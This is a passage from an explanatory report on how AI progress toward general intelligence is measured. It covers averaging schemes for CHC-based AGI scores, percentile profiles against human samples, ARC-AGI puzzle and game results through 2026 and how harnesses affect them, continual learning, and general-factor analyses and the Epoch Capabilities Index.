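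The type of average affects the overall score much more than the weights do. With an arithmetic mean, a strong domain can make up for a weak one. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a zero in one domain makes the overall score zero, however high the others are. Switching to it lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 0%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean for this reason. A system could seem general while failing completely at something essential, such as memory. He proposes using a whole family of means, in which a number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

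AGI(p) = (average of each domain score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. For a system with scores of 90 and 10 in two domains, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

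Fourati then averages AGI(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives the area under the curve divided by 2.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over the range** | **7%** | **24%** |

Fourati's figure of 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*, which makes little difference. His geometric mean is 16%, but the true one is zero. He replaces each score of zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, and 16% corresponds to using one millionth of full marks. Using 1% of full marks would raise the geometric mean to about 39%, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

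The result also depends on how the domains are divided. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues follow a later version of CHC theory that separates them. If we combine the two domains by averaging their scores, GPT-5 gets 20% for long-term memory. Its arithmetic mean across the resulting nine domains rises only slightly, to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%.

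Splitting domains has the opposite effect. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the separate skills within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score there falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if each skill counts equally. The drop comes from GPT-5's zero on card sorting. If the average is strict enough, dividing a system's abilities finely enough to find one it lacks can bring its score close to zero.

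This measure can also sharply lower a person's score. Suppose a blind woman gets full marks in nine domains and zero in visual processing. Her arithmetic mean would be 90%, but Fourati's measure would give her only about 38%. Her actual score would be even lower, because the working memory domain includes tests with images. Yet few of us would conclude that she lacks general intelligence, since she can use her other abilities to do most of what other adults do.

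Fourati has a good argument for taking weak domains seriously, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with it. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst component, and say a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain as well as the total.

Which average is better depends on how tasks use the abilities. If each task needed just one ability, a system with nine out of ten could do 90% of the tasks, and the arithmetic mean would be right. If every task needed all ten, the same system could do none of them. Real tasks fall between these cases. Explaining a clause in a lease takes reading, knowledge and reasoning but no memory of last week, while managing a building for a year takes nearly everything on the list. Neither paper measures how often real tasks combine the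 ten abilities, so the choice of average is largely a matter of judgement.

Fourati also notes that his totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are close to the models' scores on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. His finding that models with similar averages can differ greatly in balance is more useful. He found this by applying the measure to the results of four 2025 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 17 ordinary benchmarks.

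His approach can also exaggerate progress. He imagines a later model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of zero on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, but under his formula the coherence score more than doubles, from 24% to about 55%. This doesn't mean that general intelligence has doubled, because the model has improved in only one domain and is still poor at it.

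### Placing systems among real people

Burnell and colleagues avoid most of these problems by not calculating a total. Their framework, published in March 2026, draws on psychology and neuroscience more widely and lists ten faculties:

- perception, or extracting information from the senses;
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking;
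- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses;
- problem solving;
- social cognition, or understanding and responding to other people.

The last two faculties combine several of the others. Mathematics and reading, which make up a fifth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, are not separate faculties here. Attention, metacognition and social cognition are more prominent.

Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, in different formats and levels of difficulty. The tasks should stay private, because a model trained on them could simply repeat the answers, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. The evaluators would then give the same tasks to the representative sample of adults described earlier. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

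A percentile gives "human level" a definite meaning. Evaluators can check whether a system is at the 30th or the 70th percentile in attention, whereas "well-educated adult" leaves them to decide what such a person can do. But percentiles can distort the differences between scores. If 95% of adults score 19 or 20 out of 20 on an easy memory test, a model that scores 18 falls in the bottom 5%, along with a model that scores 3.

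Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real-world settings. Most adults would probably fall below the median in at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The true proportion is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A system could therefore miss this standard and still have a more balanced profile than many people.

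The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, so they aren't evidence about any actual model. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks are not good enough to profile real models. Good tests are especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the better benchmarks are public, so models may have been trained on them.

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind launched a competition with Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. An entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), explains that the contest was held because current benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new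 problem or matched it to something in its training data.

Entrants could run their tests on a selection of leading models, but no one can convert a model's score to a percentile until a representative sample of people has taken the same test. The competition was therefore only a first step toward a measured profile.

### Evidence from 2026

The CHC-based scores also don't cover any model released in 2026. In August of that year, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models may much more easily earn some of the points GPT-5 missed, such as those for visual reasoning. Other studies from 2026 compare models with people in different ways, and their results can't be converted to the same scale.

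*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests models and three groups of people on 13 mental functions, including the ability to work out what others think. The best model outperformed all three groups on nine of the functions but not the other four, which fits a jagged profile.

In the study, scores on a function also varied much more among models than among the groups of people, with an average range of 45.27 against 9.44. This is weaker evidence of jaggedness than it seems, because the human figure compares group averages, which vary less than individuals do, and the model figure includes both weak and strong models. A large difference between two models also doesn't show that either one is uneven across functions.

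*CogGym* (2026) measures how closely models reproduce people's judgements, rather than how many answers they get right. It covers 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 published papers and tests 50 LLMs. The best models explained 59% of the variation in human judgements in text experiments, 58% with images and 43% with video. To estimate how high a score could reasonably be, the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other and found agreement of 92% to 95%.

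Larger and newer models matched people better, but this match improved much more slowly than performance on mathematics and coding, which is good evidence that progress has been uneven. A model can differ from people by being more accurate than they are, so the slower improvement is not direct evidence of weak everyday reasoning. The differences still matter for predicting how a model will behave, because people tend to expect human reactions from a system that talks like a human.

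### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A test that works well for people may not measure the same ability in a model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that psychologists have carefully standardised these tests so that different testers follow the same procedure. But standardisation doesn't establish that an adapted question measures the same property in an AI system, or that scores mean the same thing for systems with different designs.

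When a person repeats a list of digits, we learn something about her short-term memory, which also affects how well she can do mental arithmetic or follow a long sentence. An LLM has the digits in its prompt throughout the test. Its perfect score shows that it can copy from the prompt, but may be much weaker evidence of how well it can do arithmetic or follow long sentences.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of difference in *CogBattery* by giving text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with public weights. One was the n-back task, in which a person sees a series of letters and reports when the current letter matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. In a two-back task, the second K in "K, R, K" is a match. The second R in "K, R, R" is a lure, because it matches the letter one step back instead of two.

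Like people, the models showed the well-known effect of responding to lures more often than to control items. But they also made an error that people rarely make, reporting far more matches where nothing resembled one. The shared effect therefore doesn't show that the models do the task the way people do.

The same study provides evidence about metacognition, one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues found few good tests. Most models' confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. When the models could bet on their answers, most always chose the same bet, including some that usually answered correctly. Such an assistant could be right most of the time and still not help a user decide which answers to check. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

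If human categories such as memory and reasoning also describe how abilities are organised in LLMs, a model's score on one task in a category should help predict its scores on the others. Hou and colleagues found that their cognitive groupings predicted scores no more reliably than random groupings of the same size, which is the most important result for CHC-based scores. With 13 tasks, the study can't rule out that some human categories fit LLMs, but it suggests we shouldn't assume that a model that scores well on one memory test will do well on another, as we often can with people.

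*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the claims that people may want to make with such scores. Describing how a model did on certain tasks requires little more than a fair sample and correct marking. Using the score to predict how the model will do at other work requires evidence from that work. Saying that the score measures working memory requires still more, including evidence that the tasks are related to each other in AI systems as the theory predicts.

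The paper mentions a case in which human psychological questionnaires failed to predict how LLMs behave. Researchers ranked LLMs by their answers to the questionnaires and by their behaviour on matching tasks, and the rankings didn't agree. For sexism and racism, they ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, which a model can misreport, so the result doesn't show that tests of mathematics or memory would fail in the same way. It is still a good reason to check whether a human test predicts a model's actual work before relying on the test.

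Most of these objections don't undermine the case for a jagged profile, because it can rest on a description of what models did. GPT-5 passed university-level mathematics tests but couldn't recall a phone number in a new session, whether or not "long-term memory" is the right name for what it lacked. The objections are a bigger problem for the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to human intelligence. Part of the contrast with people also comes from the choice of domains, since CHC theory was built from tests of human beings. If the list had separate domains for translating between 50 languages, summarising a long book in a minute and programming in a dozen computer languages, most people would score zero in several domains.

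## How well do language models learn tasks that are new to them?

The strongest LLMs now learn unfamiliar puzzles and small games about as well as people do, at least within a single session. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September, although a change of harness accounts for part of the rise. Learning that lasts beyond a session has improved much less, and an ordinary conversation still doesn't change an LLM's weights.

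Chollet argued that a system can look general if its training covered the tests. Only a task from outside its training can show whether it is general, and such tasks are hard to find for an LLM. Even a newly invented card game may resemble many games described online.

### Three kinds of learning

An LLM could learn that card game in any of these ways:

- *Within one prompt.* Someone types the rules, and the model plays with the rules in front of it. This is in-context learning, and its effects end with the session.
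- *Through stored notes.* The harness saves a line such as "never lead with a queen" and puts it in the prompt the next time someone wants to play. The lesson lasts as long as the notes do, but it helps only if the harness finds the right note and the model applies it.
- *Through a change to the weights.* Further training on the game alters the network itself, so the model can play without any reminder.

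A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. The ARC-AGI tests, which provide most of the evidence on how models handle new tasks, mainly measure learning within a session.

### Puzzles with an unstated rule

ARC-AGI-1 is the current name of ARC, the set of puzzles that Chollet designed in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a very small invented example, in which R is red, B is blue, G is grey and a dot is an empty square:

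```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
R . .     . . .      . . B     . . .      R . B
. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  . . B      . . .  →  ?
. . .     R . .      . . G     . . G      G . .
```

In both examples, coloured squares fall until something blocks them. A solver who saw only the first example might think they move to the bottom row, but in the second the blue square stops one row short because the grey square is in its way. Under this rule, the red square in the test grid lands on top of the grey one, and the blue square drops to the bottom row.

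Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, and the rules require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder puzzles that combine several rules. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the coloured shapes outside it, and fit each shape into its matching hole.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 comes from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the researchers tested 407 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The human baseline of 100% therefore means that the group as a whole solved every puzzle. Individual participants solved about 66% of the test grids they attempted, and their occupation and experience with mathematics or programming made no clear difference.

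### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes 135 of them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a way through levels that get harder. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

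The score depends on how many actions the system needs. For each completed level, the testers divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

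Similar scores can therefore reflect different kinds of performance. A system that finishes all five levels in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

The foundation recruited 486 people and had ten of them try each game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The baseline for each level comes from the middle of the results of the people who completed that level, so those who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

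Test designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, rather than sampling new tasks at random. A low score therefore exaggerates how far a model falls behind people on unfamiliar tasks in general. For the same reason, catching up with people on such a test is a greater achievement than catching up on a random selection of tasks.

### The course of the scores

The figures in the table come from the two papers, ARC Prize's running list (*Results*), and the foundation's report on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are families of models, and the list gives each family one score per test.

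| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 95.0% (GPT-6) | 99.9% |
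| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The list omits the harness used for each score. Its ARC-AGI-3 figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the result with OpenAI's harness, so the November scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (99.1%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (97.7%) probably also come from the companies' own harnesses.

Only the strongest LLMs can now learn new games, and many others are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Success at the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee success at the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3.

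### How the models of early 2026 failed

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 recordings of their play to find out why the scores were so low. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth action and the key that poured paint by its sixth. It never combined these facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

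The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. In other recordings, models mention Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A slight visual resemblance was enough to make a model spend its actions testing rules that didn't apply.

Finally, winning a level could reinforce a model's misunderstanding of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that the model still finished it in 37 actions. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

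The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. Some of this indecision may have come from the harness. OpenAI later found that the harness was deleting the reasoning of another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, which would make a model seem unable to commit to a theory.

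### Which failures remain

GPT-6 Astra has largely overcome the first and last of these problems on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and kept notes in its own shorthand. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

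The strongest models may still rely on familiar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move. But it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This result comes from one game and a model older than Astra, but it shows that a large gain on one test of novelty can hide a loss on another.

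Models are also weak at deciding for themselves what to remember. Astra lost more than a third of the available score with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The games also leave out a good deal of real learning. In them, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite way to win, whereas someone starting a new job has to cope with colleagues who change their minds and goals that nobody has fully worked out.

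### How much of the rise comes from the harness?

The effect of the harness is the easiest to measure, because testers can run the same model in two different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) set out to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and dropped the oldest actions once the record passed 175,000 characters. This left GPT-5.6 Sol with a list of its recent actions and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them.

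OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of dropping it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the foundation later found the same pattern itself, when Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

These settings helped the model remember its own work and contained no hints about the games. Other harnesses do contain hints, including one that researchers at Duke University built while they had access to three public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human solutions, to show how little a score on them can mean. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a more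 serious system, Tycho, also with a reported score of 100%, but its developers could study the games beforehand.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, because it treats every company's model alike. The companies' own harnesses seem fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. But the choice of harness can't explain most of the progress, because the best score under the standard conditions rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months.

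### Computation, reasoning or practice?

Letting systems work longer on each puzzle was important to early progress on ARC-AGI-1. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up ordinary LLMs more than 10,000-fold, but the best score by any method stayed around 34%. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% when it worked for longer, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

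Extra work on each problem also helped on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, tested a harness from the company Poetiq that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. With it, the model's score rose from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31 per puzzle.

Computation is a weaker explanation for Astra's results. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting and 96.7% at "none", and the "none" run cost more. The setting mattered much more with the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% at "none". A higher setting therefore did not always produce a better score.

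Astra is still expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for the 55 games in that set, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost the foundation about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

It is hard to tell whether a model's higher scores come from better reasoning or from practice on similar puzzles. Chollet and Knoop's team gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does, so it had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. A developer could go further and have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. The team believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose, but can't say how much it raised the scores.

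ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Its private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less. Practice on puzzle games in general could still help a lot, and the format was already public when the models released since the summer of 2026 came out. The foundation attributes Opus 5's gain to better logical reasoning, but Ning considers the mixed results on Witness more consistent with training on puzzle games.

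The history of the tests fits both accounts. Scores have fallen sharply with each new format. A version of o3 that scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 got 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.6 got 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Models have then caught up faster each time, taking about five years, then 16 months, then six. Memorising puzzles doesn't easily explain why they used fewer actions than people on games they had never seen, but models with a fully general ability to learn shouldn't have scored so much lower on a new format, even allowing for the poor harness.

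The most likely explanation is that training on many kinds of problems gave the models real skill at exploring and inferring rules, and that this skill works best on problems similar to the ones they practised. Chollet and Knoop's team goes further and claims that AI reasoning works only in fields that the training data covers and where a program can check the answers, while human reasoning has no such limit. The claim about humans is doubtful, because people also reason much better about familiar subjects, as Pennachin and Goertzel pointed out using probability problems as an example.

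### How much data do people and models need?

Over a whole education, people need far less text than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta reports that it trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the model processed more than 100,000 times as many words as the child.

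This ratio overstates the difference in some ways. The child also learns from years of seeing, hearing and handling things, which a count of words leaves out. Llama also learns more from its text than she does from the words she hears, such as how to discuss contract law in a dozen languages. A model trained only to hold a 13-year-old's conversation would need less text than Llama did, though probably still much more than the child.

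Another common reply is that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance. Her brain is predisposed to see the world as objects, expect things to fall and pay attention to faces. A language model starts with random weights, so on this view its training has to provide both what a child inherits and what she learns. This is a good reason not to treat the ratio as a measure of how badly LLMs learn.

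But evolution can't have supplied most of what the child knows. The human genome has about three billion letters, which a computer could store in less than a gigabyte, and only part of it affects the brain. It can't contain English vocabulary, the rules of the road or a card game learned this morning. Evolution must have supplied mostly a few basic expectations and an efficient way of learning. Critics say LLMs lack that efficiency, so the reply explains the human advantage but doesn't remove it.

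In ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions on each level as the human baseline. This suggests that, once trained, it can learn a small new game from fewer actions than most people.

Astra would not automatically rate as the better learner on Chollet's measure, which divides by prior knowledge as well as experience. The number of actions measures only experience. The designers tried to make prior knowledge equal by using only ideas that everyone has, which works if no other knowledge helps. If Astra practised on thousands of similar games, it started with a great deal of relevant knowledge, and its score on Chollet's measure could be much lower than a person's. Human testers have played video games too, though nowhere near as many. Nobody can calculate the difference without knowing what OpenAI trained Astra on.

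### Learning that lasts

The simplest way for a model to keep what it learns is to write it down. Agno had GPT-5.6 play ARC-AGI-3 games and save notes, then gave the notes to a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The smaller model's score rose from 37.3 to 96.4, and it used a third as many tokens per game. These figures come from Agno itself, which sells agent software. The games were also public and already described in the notes, so the results show that one model can use another's lessons but provide little evidence about learning a new game. Using saved lessons is still helpful in many jobs, since an office assistant handles the same forms and procedures every week.

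Notes can also preserve mistakes. If Opus 4.7 had written down its theory about teleporting, every later session would have started with the same error. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that tries to prevent this. It reviews its notes at regular intervals and whenever it finishes a level or loses a game. It also rates its confidence in each note from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule it has confirmed repeatedly). Karten runs the agent on the 25 public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

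A model can learn without notes by changing its weights, and this works well for a single puzzle. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition used test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on a puzzle's examples before answering. Their entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for about $0.20 per puzzle. A tiny network called CompressARC starts from random weights for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle, in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but nothing it learns from one puzzle carries over to the next.

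Keeping new knowledge without losing old knowledge is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage and then trained it on that material. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the passage again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

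*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), measured how much a model forgets by teaching it new facts and then testing it on unrelated questions it had previously answered well. Ordinary training, which can adjust every weight, reduced its score on those questions by 89%. The researchers then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts. This model learned the facts just as well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

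An 11% loss is a big improvement, but the losses would add up if a model repeated the process every week. People can learn a card game without forgetting a tenth of their French. Because of this forgetting, it is safer for a company to leave a model's weights alone between releases than to let each conversation change them, which helps explain why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

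## Can one line rank both machines and people?

One line can rank LLMs fairly well, because a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on most others. It doesn't work for a chess engine, an LLM and a person. They are good at different things, so their order depends on how much each kind of task counts.

### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general factor, g, explains the pattern. Krakauer (2026) says in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

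Researchers look for the same pattern in LLMs by treating each model as a test-taker. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. He applied it to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, rescaled so that each benchmark contributed one unit of variation. The weighted sum accounted for 4.5 of the five units, or 90%. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, it would have accounted for a little more than one.

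In a larger study in 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained less of the variation, about 66%. According to Krakauer's summary, they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly showed what models had learned and gave little evidence of reasoning about new problems.

The pattern extends beyond academic subjects to creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models and six areas of creativity, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. The factor explained more of the variation on tests marked by an LLM (85.5%) than on tests marked by a formula (73.6%). Some of its strength may therefore come from LLM judges rewarding the same qualities in every kind of work, but most of it remains without them.

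Other analyses have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the earliest, a 2023 study of 29 LLMs led by Burnell, who later led the Google DeepMind framework. That study found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, though models that were good at one tended to be good at the others. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors are larger than chance would produce. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to differences in which tests and models were selected, and no study has yet used a representative selection.

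### Where the factor comes from

A strong general factor can appear even if the models don't share a single general ability. In a school where some pupils miss half their lessons, marks in French and chemistry will rise and fall together, although no single ability produces both. LLM developers train their models on overlapping collections of text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks, which could have a similar effect. The benchmarks may also test overlapping skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, and treats it partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

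Progress over time also strengthens the factor. If psychologists tested four-year-olds and adults together, scores on nearly all the tests would correlate, because the adults would do better on everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes the same point about models released years apart.

Krakauer corrected for release date by estimating the score expected from each model's date, then analysing only how far the model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated. So the improvement in newer models explains only part of the factor.

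The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. He thinks developers had begun to specialise, for example in reasoning or programming. But each figure comes from only seven models. A later drop to 64%, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, comes from four models, which he accepts are too few to confirm a second factor.

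Krakauer also argues that the models trade one ability against another, because most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the first component. This is weak evidence of a trade-off. Removing the component leaves only how far a model's result on each of the five benchmarks lies above or below that model's general level, and these five differences must roughly cancel out. This cancelling alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

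### Why a general factor doesn't measure generality

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from each other. It doesn't tell us how evenly any one of them performs. Consider three invented LLMs and a chess engine, each scored out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Model C | 80 | 90 | 15 |
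| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Among the three LLMs, every pair of subjects is perfectly correlated, so a single component explains 100% of the variation. All three are terrible at chess, but the analysis can't detect a weakness that the whole group shares, because it measures only differences between models.

The opposite can happen too. If ten systems all scored about 90 in every subject, with small random differences, each would perform evenly across subjects, but the group would have no general factor. To measure one system's breadth, researchers need a calculation based on its own successes and failures, such as the normalised generality described earlier.

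The result also depends on the group tested. Adding the chess engine changes the correlation between mathematics and chess from 1 to −0.83. Since these studies include only language models, they can't show that engines or people belong on the same line. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), another factor analysis of LLMs, describes its analogy with human testing as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

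Krakauer's scores for individual models could easily lead readers to misinterpret the factor. On his scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 gets 58 and OpenAI's o1-preview gets 100. GPT-4's score means that it falls a little over halfway between the worst and best of his 19 models, not that it is 58% general. Adding a stronger model to the group would lower GPT-4's score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI ranks models on a single line with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The argument for using one number is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

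Few models have taken all the tests, so Epoch estimates how hard each test is from the models that took several. If one model scores 95% on a school exam and 20% on a university exam, the university exam is probably much harder. A second model that scores 60% on the university exam can then rank above a third that scores 97% on the school exam, even though they took no exam in common.

Epoch AI sets the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. To show what a value means in practice, it fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model at any point on the index. Ten more points might raise the expected score from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with a steep curve, but only from 45% to 55% on one with a shallow curve.

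In the 1 September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-rated model, scores 162. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a point comes from the statistical model, so the index is better evidence that newer models are ahead than of how far ahead they are.

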